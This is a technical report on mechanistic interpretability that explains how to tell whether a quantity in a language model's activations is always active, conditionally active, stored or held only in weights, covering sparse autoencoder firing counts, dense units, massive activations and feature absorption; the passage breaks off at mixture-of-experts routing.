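# Which internal computations of neural networks are active at every step and which are latent

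## What it means for a computation to be active or latent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. To get from the text to the prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, try to work out which quantities these numbers represent, such as a position in the text, a character's anger, or the likely success of a plan. Some quantities are present at almost every word. Others are computed only when the text makes them relevant, stored until something triggers their retrieval, or not computed at all on the current input,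 though the weights could compute them on a different one. Anyone who wants to monitor a model through its activations needs to know which kind of quantity they are measuring, because a measurement at the wrong word can miss a quantity that determines the answer a page later.

### How a transformer processes text

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a numbered position. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and in a language model it ends in a prediction of the next token. The model generates text by making one pass per token and adding each chosen token to the input for the next pass.

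At each position the pass begins with a vector, a list of numbers that belongs to the token standing there. This vector goes up through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and neither part replaces the vector: each computes an update from it and adds the update on. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

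$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the blocks below have added. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer writes stays until another layer deletes it by writing the negative, and they saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do such clearing. A quantity can thus be present at layer 10 and gone by layer 30 of the same position, so a claim that something is "present at this token" needs a layer attached.

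The MLP works on every position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention block contains many heads, and each head computes three short vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head at position $t$ compares its query with the keys at position $t$ and all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to its own stream:

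$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors (often 64 or 128), and $W_O$ is a weight matrix that maps the result back to the width of the stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values and $W_O$ determine what information it passes on.

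Keys and values at a position depend only on the text up to that position, so software that runs a model computes them once and caches them for later tokens. For a model with 64 layers and a stream of 8,192 entries, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the cache for about 8,000 tokens at 8 GiB, at one byte per number. This is roughly a million numbers per token, 128 times as many as the stream holds at one layer of one position. Many models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among heads, but it still holds far more numbers than the stream does at any one point.

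Each position has its own residual stream, which runs through the layers rather than along the text. Position 200 starts from the vector for its own token and gets any information about token 10 through attention during the forward pass. If a state appears to last for a hundred tokens, the model has rebuilt it at each position.

### Quantities as directions

How could a character's anger appear among 8,192 numbers? Single entries are poor candidates. Individual neurons, the units in an MLP's middle layer, often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a quantity corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space with one axis for each entry in the vector. A reading is then the dot product of the stream with that direction:

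$$r_t = u \cdot h_t .$$

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each activation vector as lying more or less far along thousands of such directions at once. This assumption often works, but a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, an example from Barez and colleagues' survey, need not be the only structure in the network that represents refusal. A flat reading along one direction is therefore weaker evidence about the quantity it represents than about the direction itself.

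A dot product also always yields a number, so the anger direction gives a reading, say 0.3, even on a sentence about kitchen tiles. An observer can learn something about Anna from that reading only if it would have been different had Anna been calm.

### Why "executed" is not enough

An ordinary transformer runs nearly all of its computations at every token, so calling a computation active when it is running, as in everyday usage, distinguishes very little. A dense model, which has a single MLP per layer, multiplies by practically all its weights at every token, using about two arithmetic operations per weight. A model with 16 billion weights therefore performs about 32 billion operations on each token, whether it is "the" or "furious". The everyday sense is slightly more useful for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs in each layer and send each token to only a few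 of them, typically two according to How To Scale Your Model. In descriptions of these models, "activated parameters" means the weights that run. Within the chosen experts, however, practically all the weights still run, whatever the token.

Running is also compatible with having no consequence at all. Take a piece of a weight matrix of the form $a b^\top$, which reads along direction $b$ and writes along direction $a$. Applied to the stream it gives

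$$(a b^\top) h = (b \cdot h)\, a .$$

If the stream has no component along $b$, the result is zero, even though the processor has done all the multiplications. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to think that networks do not use all their parameters on every input. Its other example is a neuron whose activation function outputs zero and so does not pass on what its input weights computed.

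So "active" has to mean something stronger. It could mean that a computation fired on an input, or that it had an effect. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) combines the two meanings in the question that activation-based methods are used to answer about an input: "what fired and what did it do?"

One candidate definition of "active" is that the reading $r_t$ at position $t$ lowers an observer's uncertainty about the quantity $q$, across texts that differ in $q$ (Anna is angry in some and calm in others). In information theory, this is written $I(q; r_t) > 0$.

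The other is that the quantity affects the output. We can test this by setting the reading to a neutral value, running the rest of the forward pass, and comparing the new next-token probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original $p$. One measure of the difference is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)$, which is zero only when they are equal.

A quantity may be perfectly readable and still change nothing when removed. A quantity can also affect the output without carrying any information about the text. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention including an entry in the stream that always equals one, so that constant terms can be absorbed into the weights. Deleting that entry could damage every prediction. Two pieces of a network can also both matter but cancel each other out, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which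 tries to define a piece of the weights as "inactive" if removing it does no harm, considers a stricter definition to exclude that case.

### The five cases

Combining the two senses with the question of where a quantity sits gives five cases.

- Always active: the quantity takes an informative value at nearly every token position, whatever the text is about. Position in the text is a natural candidate. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) cites earlier work that found directions for position and others, always active, for entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token prediction is.
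- Conditionally active: the quantity takes an informative value only on some inputs or at some positions. A direction for anger that rises during a quarrel and stays at its baseline through a recipe would be one.
- Stored: the model computed the quantity at an earlier position, and attention can retrieve it, but it is absent from the residual stream at the present position.
- Readable but unused: a probe, which is a simple classifier or regressor trained to predict a quantity from activations, recovers it, yet it has no effect on the output along any route that anyone has tested.
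- Held only in the weights: the model does not compute the quantity on the present input, though another input or a small change to the model would bring it out. While a model processes a description of a kitchen, the capital of France is presumably in this condition.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives an example of storage. The paper finds that, in stories where characters act and sometimes see each other act, the model tags characters and objects with ordering labels at their own tokens. It proposes that one copy of a label stays at the earlier sentence as an address, while another moves to later tokens as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the content. A probe applied to the later token before that match might well detect the pointer but not the content.

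A case describes a quantity at a given position and layer, and the same quantity can change case as the text goes on. Anger may be conditionally active over a whole story and stored during the stretches when its reading is flat. A quantity classed as "readable but unused" may still have an effect through a route nobody has tested. Barez and colleagues' definition excludes readable but unused quantities from features, because it requires a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

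### Two meanings of "latent"

From here on, "latent" covers the last three cases: stored, readable but unused, and held only in the weights. Research papers often use the word differently. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts, and many papers call each entry in its hidden layer a "latent". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines the term this way in its glossary, and adds that a latent is something the autoencoder has learned, as distinct from a feature of the data. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls a latent active whenever its value is above zero. In this usage a latent can be active, and a "dense latent" is one that fires on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. This report calls such an entry an SAE unit, whether or not it is active.

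"Latent space" is another name for activation space. "Feature" is also ambiguous, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to: single neurons, directions, SAE dictionary elements and nodes in a circuit.

"Latent" is used here in a sense close to an established one in the study of human memory. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* gives the example of a speaker who is asked a two-part question after a talk. The part the speaker is answering is the active item. The other part, which is held for later and kept from interfering, is latent. This corresponds to the stored case. *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* uses the term "passive representation" for something different, a capacity that lies dormant in the connections between neurons. That is closer to what a network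 holds only in its weights.

### Anna at token 200

Suppose a story says at token 10 that Anna is angry. By token 200 it has moved on to a neutral description of a kitchen, and later someone asks how Anna feels. An investigator can measure the residual stream at token 200 along a direction for Anna's anger, remove that direction there and see whether the output changes, or wait for the question. The results should differ depending on whether the computation is active or latent at token 200.

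| Case | Reading at token 200 | Removal at token 200 | Later question about Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | Shows anger, as at tokens 150 and 250 | Shifts the prediction, perhaps slightly | Right answer; the reading never lapsed |
| Conditionally active | Baseline, the same as if Anna were calm | No change | Reading rises again if the question calls for it |
| Stored | Baseline | No change | Right answer, which depends on keys and values from earlier tokens |
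| Readable but unused | Shows anger | No change, then or later | Answer, right or wrong, does not depend on this reading |
| Held only in the weights | Baseline, as at every token so far | No change | Wrong or chance-level answer until a different prompt or a little retraining brings out the right one |

Conditional activity, storage and absence all give a flat reading and a harmless removal at token 200, so tests at that position alone can't distinguish them. The later question provides more evidence. If the model answers it correctly, the investigator can rerun the story with Anna calm and replace the original keys and values at the early tokens with those from the new run. If the answer changes to "calm", it came from storage. The swap may have to cover more than token 10, because the tokens just after it can hold copies. Conditional activity doesn't depend on where a value comes from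 when it returns, so Anna's anger could fit both that row and the row for storage.

The removal test also has a weakness on this passage. Anger has little bearing on a sentence about tiles, so removing its direction might barely change the next-token prediction even if the model uses it. Removing it only at token 200 would probably leave the later answer intact too, even if the state were always active, because attention could reconstruct it from neighbouring positions. A fairer test removes the direction at every position after the opening and measures how the later answer changes.

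The row for weights needs a qualification. The word "angry" is in the text and its keys and values are in the cache regardless, but the computation that ties the word to Anna would be missing.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested a case like this in a real model. They found that emotion readings followed the local text and rose again when a person reappeared in it.

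### The order of tests

An investigator who starts with a quantity and no idea of its case can take the tests in this order.

1. Count firing. Run the model over a large body of ordinary text and record the share of tokens on which a unit exceeds a stated threshold. This needs no theory of what the unit means, and it separates units that are nearly always on from those that are rarely on.
2. Find the weights used. Estimate which pieces of the weights a given token needs, since all of them run.
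3. Probe. Train a classifier to recover the quantity from the activations. Success shows that the information is there, and leaves open whether anything uses it.
4. Follow the quantity over tokens. Anna's anger might hold steady from token 10 to the question, or drop out and come back.
5. Intervene. Remove the direction (ablation), replace it with its value from another run (activation patching) or add more of it (steering), and measure the output.
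6. Check the intervention. An added vector can push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, and the effect may then belong to the push.
7. Try to elicit what is absent. If every reading is flat and every removal harmless, change the prompt, or retrain the model slightly, and see whether the quantity appears. A failure here counts only against the prompts and the training that the investigator tried.

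## Counting how often a unit fires

Researchers usually count the firings of sparse autoencoder units rather than of single neurons, because single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. The count depends on the autoencoder's training, the text given to the model and the definition of a firing.

### From activations to units

An SAE takes an activation vector $h$ from one layer, usually the residual stream at one token position, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which concerns a variant called the JumpReLU autoencoder, gives the standard pair of equations, an encoder and a decoder:

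$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(h) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder turns the $n$ numbers in $h$ into $M$ unit values, none of them negative, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies each value by that unit's own direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results to a fixed bias vector. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

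$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(h)),$$

where $S$ grows with the activity of the units. It can be the sum of their values (an L1 penalty) or the number that are above zero (L0). A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest values, setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each unit and outputs zero below it.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term in a sparse autoencoder's loss is directly tied to what the language model does. The investigator chooses the sparsity term, which influences every frequency measured afterwards. On toy data with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an autoencoder learned the correct features only when its L0, the average number of units active per input, was set correctly.

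### Threshold and corpus

Once the investigator has chosen a layer, a corpus of $N$ tokens and a threshold $\theta$, the firing frequency of unit $i$ is

$$\hat p_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,f_i(h_t) > \theta\,].$$

At $\theta = 0$, these frequencies add up to the average number of units active per token, so the mean frequency is that number divided by $M$. One public autoencoder for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 units, of which about 80 are active on an average token, according to Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom. Its mean frequency is therefore about 0.5%, and a unit active on 10% of tokens fires about 20 times as often as average.

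Suppose a unit takes the values 0, 0, 0.3, 0, 2.1, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0 and 3.0 on ten tokens. It fires on 50% of them at a threshold of zero, 20% at 1.5 and 10% at 2.5. Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 for the small model GPT-2, to reduce noise from weak activations. No threshold is the correct one, so a frequency is hard to interpret unless its threshold is also reported.

Whether a unit fires also depends on the autoencoder's own cut-off. In a TopK model, a unit can be inactive on a token because $k$ other units had larger values there, even if its own input has not changed. In a JumpReLU model, a direction may carry information below the learned threshold. For that reason, when *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* looked for units that track position, it measured the projection of the residual stream onto each unit's direction, whether or not the unit had fired.

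The choice of corpus affects the count at least as much. If a unit for drug dosages fired on 5% of tokens in clinical notes and nowhere else, and clinical notes supplied a thousandth of the tokens in a web corpus, the unit would fire on 0.005% of tokens in the web corpus. The treatment of special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, can also affect the count. Clarke and colleagues found that this marker produced strong co-activation among units in Gemma 2 2B, and excluded special tokens from their counts for that model.

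The text used to train the autoencoder also affects which units exist to be counted. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an autoencoder trained on broad text uses its limited number of units for frequent, generic patterns. They instead trained autoencoders on 195,000 clinical question-and-answer examples, and these explained up to 20% more of the variance in the activations. A general-purpose autoencoder could therefore lack a unit for a medical quantity that the language model computes.

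### Zero firings in a million tokens

What follows if a unit never fires? If tokens were independent and the unit's true frequency were $p$, the chance of seeing no firing in $N$ tokens would be $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a unit never fires in 1,000,000 independent tokens, the upper bound on its firing rate is therefore about 3 per million tokens. At that rate, the unit would still fire about 300,000 times in a service that processes a hundred billion tokens.

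The same limit applies to units that researchers call "dead". *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) follows a common convention and counts a unit as dead if it has not fired on the last 10 million training tokens. If firings on different tokens are independent, this bounds the unit's firing rate at 0.3 per million tokens. The bound is rough because the unit's weights were still changing over those tokens.

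Tokens in one document are not independent, and this loosens the bound, perhaps by a lot. A unit for chess openings may fire fifty times in one article and never in the next thousand. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens per document and $\rho$ the correlation between firings in the same document. Take a million tokens made up of 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. With $\rho = 0.05$ the divisor is about 51, the effective sample shrinks to fewer than 20,000 tokens, and the bound rises to roughly 150 per million. In the extreme case, where a unit fires on all of a document or none of it, the sample holds only 1,000 observations and the bound is 3 documents in a thousand. A silent unit gives no way to estimate its own $\rho$, so the investigator has to borrow a value from similar units that do fire.

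The dense-unit study found correlation of this kind in some middle-layer units, which fired over long consecutive chunks of text. It compared the average length of each unit's unbroken runs of firing with the length expected if every token were an independent draw. For a unit that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the expected length is $1/(1-p)$, or 1.25 tokens when $p$ is 20%. Because of this correlation, many short passages from different documents give a tighter bound than a few long ones with the same total number of tokens.

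"Never active" therefore means that a unit at a given layer did not fire above $\theta$ in $N$ tokens from a stated number of documents in a named corpus. The bound applies only to the kind of text sampled, so a million tokens of news articles do not bound how often the unit fires in source code.

### Units that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense units, which fire very often, are few but account for a good deal of the activity. *Jumping Ahead* found very high frequencies in fewer than 0.06% of the units in an autoencoder with 131,000 units, which is under 80. The counts in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* imply about a hundred dense units among the 16,000 for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Each of these fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average of at least ten are active at each token.

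SAE training is supposed to produce sparse units, so researchers suspected that dense units were by-products of training. These dense units typically fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and are hard to interpret.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, showed how such by-products could arise. Averaged over a batch, an L0 penalty is proportional to the mean firing frequency of all the units and takes no account of the spread. Consider 1,000 units that each fire on 1% of tokens. Now let ten of them fire on 50% and the other 990 on about 0.5%. Both arrangements have ten active units per token and incur the same penalty, so nothing discourages the second if it lowers the reconstruction error. The team then changed the penalty to one that is quadratic in frequency, which we can write as

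$$\lambda \sum_i \hat p_i \left(1 + \frac{\hat p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

With $p_0$ at 10%, the penalty rises by a tenth for a unit that fires on 1% of tokens and becomes six times as large for a unit that fires on 50%. In autoencoders with 131,000 units, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this change eliminated most units that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and made reconstruction slightly worse.

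That result shows that an investigator can remove dense units, but it doesn't show that they were artefacts, and Smith and colleagues said they were unsure whether anyone should remove them. The new penalty might have split each dense unit into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their post that describes the method, similarly objected that the dense units might be basis directions of subspaces that really are dense, in which case splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's own features.

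*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether dense units are an artifact of the training procedure. The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and identified the subspace that its dense units span. They then deleted that subspace from the activations and trained a second autoencoder on what was left. If the training procedure produced dense units from any input, the second autoencoder should have learned new ones, but it learned very few. As a control, they deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense units instead, and the retrained autoencoder still learned many dense ones. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 units. The number of dense units also settled within the first 100,000 or so training steps and didn't fall with longer training.

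The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that changing the random starting point of training left the dense subspace much the same but changed the individual units in it. This is much better evidence that the subspace is a property of the language model than that any single dense unit is. Almost any set of directions that spans the subspace rebuilds it equally well, so a unit may be an arbitrary mixture of two quantities that both vary all the time.

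The retraining test does not rule out that dense units come from many sparse features crowded into a few shared directions, since deleting those directions would remove the units in that case too. The main study suggests that some dense units may be noisy aggregates of this kind, but it does not yet have a way to tell them from truly dense features.

### Opposite pairs

Most dense units come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The study measured this with a score for each unit,

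$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos\!\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\,\cos\!\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big),$$

which comes close to 1 when some other unit has nearly opposite weights in both the encoder and the decoder. (Two near-duplicates would also score high, but the researchers found none.) Among units that fire on more than 30% of tokens, most scored above 0.9. The pattern recurred in GPT-2, at another layer of Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

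The likely reason is that unit values cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions along a line, such as "early in the sentence" against "late in the sentence", needs one unit for each side. The workshop paper found that the two units in a pair never fire together. If each fires on 40% of tokens, the pair represents the quantity on 80%, so the frequency of a single unit can understate how often the model represents a quantity.

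### What the dense units do

The dense-unit study sorted the units of Gemma 2 2B into six groups, with a separate test for each.

The clearest results were for position units. Over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, the researchers correlated the reading along each unit's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the passage. They counted a unit as a position unit if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Units for position in the sentence and paragraph were common before layer 10, while units for position in the whole passage appeared throughout the network. In one example, adding cosmetic line breaks did not disturb a paragraph unit, so it seems to follow actual paragraphs. Position is relevant to almost any prediction, which makes it the best-supported case of an always-active quantity so far.

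Some pairs of context-binding units in the middle layers fire over long stretches, but what they respond to changes from text to text. In one passage a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along each side of a pair while it continued a passage, and a second language model judged which of the two earlier themes the continuation resembled. For the eleven most successful pairs, the judge rated the continuation unclear in only 2% to 5% of cases when comparing it with examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. The direction may work as a register that holds whichever theme is current. It could also stand for some abstract property that nobody has named, which the researchers concede is hard to rule out. If it is a register,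 the unit would count as active nearly all the time, even though its meaning would depend on the text.

The third group affects how confident the prediction is. The last step of a forward pass multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and this matrix hardly responds to some directions. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all units had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten weakest of these directions, yet these units made up 40% of the dense ones. Removing one of them lowered the entropy of the predictions, making the model more certain. The effect shrank when the researchers held the final rescaling step fixed. That fits a mechanism in which the unit lengthens the vector, rescaling then shrinks everything else in it, and the scores for different tokens move closer together. Several units in this group had almost no effect on entropy,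 so being in the group isn't enough to show that a unit has this function.

Near the output, some units raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. The study found 114 of these at layer 25, of which 21 were dense. A unit for R fired on 16% of tokens, while one for the narrower prefix "Br" fired on 0.6%. In the early layers, a group of units responds to what the study calls meaningful words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Whether a token belonged to that class predicted when many of these units fired, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

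The units in the last group align with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. There is typically one such pair at each layer. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't remove these units. Nobody has found out what they mean, so the group's label describes only their geometry. A second workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, also reports that dense units align with the main directions of variance and with a subspace of the unembedding matrix.

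These explanations cover less than half of the dense units. The groups also rest on cut-offs that the researchers chose for convenience, and most of the interpretation comes from one model with two billion parameters. The artefact claim fails for the dense subspace as a whole but could still be true of many individual units. Researchers have answered it in detail only for the minority of units whose function they have tested.

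### Always on and nearly constant

A unit that fires often does not necessarily carry much information. If a unit fires on half of all tokens, knowing whether it fired on a given token provides up to one bit. The maximum is 0.47 bits for a unit that fires on 10% of tokens and 0.08 bits for one that fires on 99%. Any further information has to come from how strongly the unit fires. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that dense units are unusually similar to the autoencoder's bias vector, the part of the reconstruction that never changes, so some of what they add may be a constant offset.

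The clearest example of a nearly constant value is a massive activation. At a few tokens in a text, a few entries of the residual stream grow to hundreds or thousands of times the normal size. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described these activations in 2024 and found them almost exclusively at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops. The same tokens often act as attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention from many attention heads regardless of what the tokens mean.

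Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how one leads to the other. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP blocks, the fourth block writes extreme values into a few entries at the first token. These values persist until block 62 writes their negatives. In between, every block rescales its input vector $h$, of length $d$, before using it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

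The huge entries dominate $\|h\|$, so dividing by it pushes all the others close to zero. The huge entries also keep almost fixed ratios to each other, so the normalized vector is nearly the same whatever the token was, with cosine similarities approaching 1. The attention keys computed from it are therefore nearly the same in every text, and some heads learn to send spare attention to those tokens.

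Massive activations occur at the first token because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of items produced massive activations there. They call the resulting vectors "implicit parameters" because the vectors behave like constants stored in the model's activations instead of its weights.

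A firing count can make a near-constant unit look rare or dead. A unit that fires only at the first token of each passage has a frequency of about 0.1% if passages are 1,024 tokens long, and zero if the investigator drops first tokens from the count. Yet it fires in every text, and attention heads at later positions use its output throughout. To detect a near-constant unit, one should hold the position fixed, vary the text and measure how much the unit's activation changes. A unit that encodes position would also barely change in that test, but it would change when the position did.

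The value can have a function even when it is uninformative. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks let the model adjust the output of its heads and bias some of them towards nearby words. To test whether sinks depend on the massive activations, they trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how widespread the sinks are.

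| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but on the input side only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function on each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The massive activations almost vanished while the sinks stayed, and predictions were no worse. So massive activations are only one way to give the heads a fixed place to attend to, and the network can do without them. The sinks aren't necessary either, since letting each head scale its output by a gate that depends on the current activations removed them with little effect on perplexity.

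Researchers still disagree about how the extreme values arise. Sun and colleagues attribute them to one or two early blocks that greatly amplify any input along a particular direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction, which is consistent with their being nearly constant. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) traces them to one entry of the stream that works as a gate. Once its value is large enough, or small enough in some models, the MLP produces the massive output. The paper also reports that an assumption behind an earlier explanation from 2026 holds in only a few models.

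### Silent units and absorbed features

Low counts can also mislead. Suppose an autoencoder has one unit for "starts with S" and another for the word "snake", and the activation at "snake" is the sum of their directions, $u_S + u_{\text{snake}}$. Using both units incurs an L0 penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "snake" unit's direction shifts to $u_S + u_{\text{snake}}$, that unit can reconstruct the activation alone, with a penalty of $\lambda$ and no extra error. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" unit that doesn't fire on "snake". An investigator counting how often that unit fires would miss this case, even though the first-letter information is still in the residual stream and the reconstruction.

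This is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified in 2024. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how a general unit develops systematic gaps wherever a more specific one can take over. For measuring when a quantity is active, these gaps are worse than random noise because they fall on whole classes of input and more data won't fill them.

The usual test for absorption uses the first letters of words, since the right answer is always known. As *AbsTopK* (2025) explains, the investigator first trains a classifier on the model's activations to find each letter's direction, then finds the unit or units that best predict the letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed if all of these main units are below $10^{-8}$ while a single other unit supplies at least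 40% of the activation's projection onto the letter direction. That unit's direction must also have some similarity to the letter's. The paper extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

Absorption can run the other way too, with the general unit taking over from the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this pays. Suppose $k$ related concepts are active at once, say apple, banana and pear, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount $\alpha$. Separate units cost $k\lambda$. One shared unit costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of about $k\alpha^2$. The shared unit is cheaper when

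$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

which is $2\alpha^2$ for two concepts and falls towards $\alpha^2$ for many. On synthetic data the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings they tried. Whether real activations are tidy enough for it to hold is a harder question. But the formula makes plain that the sparsity setting alone can silence a unit for "apple", with no change in the language model.

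Both errors could occur with Anna's anger. A unit for anger might not fire on the sentence in which Anna is "furious" because a unit for that word has absorbed this case, or a unit for strong emotion in general might have replaced the anger unit.

Firing counts can also mislead when a quantity takes many values. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 units, the autoencoder tiled the circle, and each unit fired only on its own arc. Every input had an angle, but no single unit for it would look always active in a large dictionary. The paper warns that using units for such tiling may leave rarer features without any. To measure how often a quantity like the angle is present, one can count over a group of related units or measure the activations directly along the direction of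 interest, though finding that direction requires labelled examples.

### Firing at one layer and not the next

Each count so far comes from one layer. Lawson and colleagues expected a unit that switches on at layer 5 to stay on at layers 6 and 7, because the residual stream carries information upwards. Autoencoders trained separately on each layer have different dictionaries, which makes it hard to compare units across layers, so the researchers trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as another training example. A unit then has the same encoder weights and the same direction at every layer.

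The experiments used TopK autoencoders with 32 active units per layer and token, mainly on Pythia, a family of open models. Across 10 million tokens, most units were active at several layers, but on a single prompt most were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token.

To put numbers on this, they treated a unit's activity at a token as a distribution over layers,

$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(h_{t,\ell'})},$$

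and computed its variance, which is zero if unit $j$ is active at one layer only. When they pooled all tokens, the variance for a typical unit was 54% to 88% of the variance for all units together, so units are spread widely over depth. At a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the unit's pooled variance. Translating each layer's activations into something closer to the final layer's format, with a learned map called a tuned lens, left the pattern broadly the same.

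A unit that is zero at layer 12 may therefore have fired at layer 9 on the same token. An investigator who counts at one layer should call the result a frequency at that layer, and can also record how often the unit fires in at least one layer, which will often be higher.

The finding is weaker evidence about the quantity a unit represents. A unit drops out of a TopK code when 32 others are more active. The model may also represent the same quantity in a different direction at later layers, where a different unit picks it up. Lawson and colleagues call this representation drift and consider it a serious obstacle to identifying meaningful variables with SAEs. Their autoencoders also left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Counting firings will miss any quantity in that remainder, because no unit represents it at any layer.

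## Finding which weights a token uses

A firing count describes a model's activations but doesn't identify the weights that produced them. A dense model uses practically all its weights on every token, so a record of which weights were used would not distinguish between them. For a mixture-of-experts model, such a record at least shows which experts ran.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small matrix called the router computes a score for each expert from the residual stream $h$ at that position. The layer then runs the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

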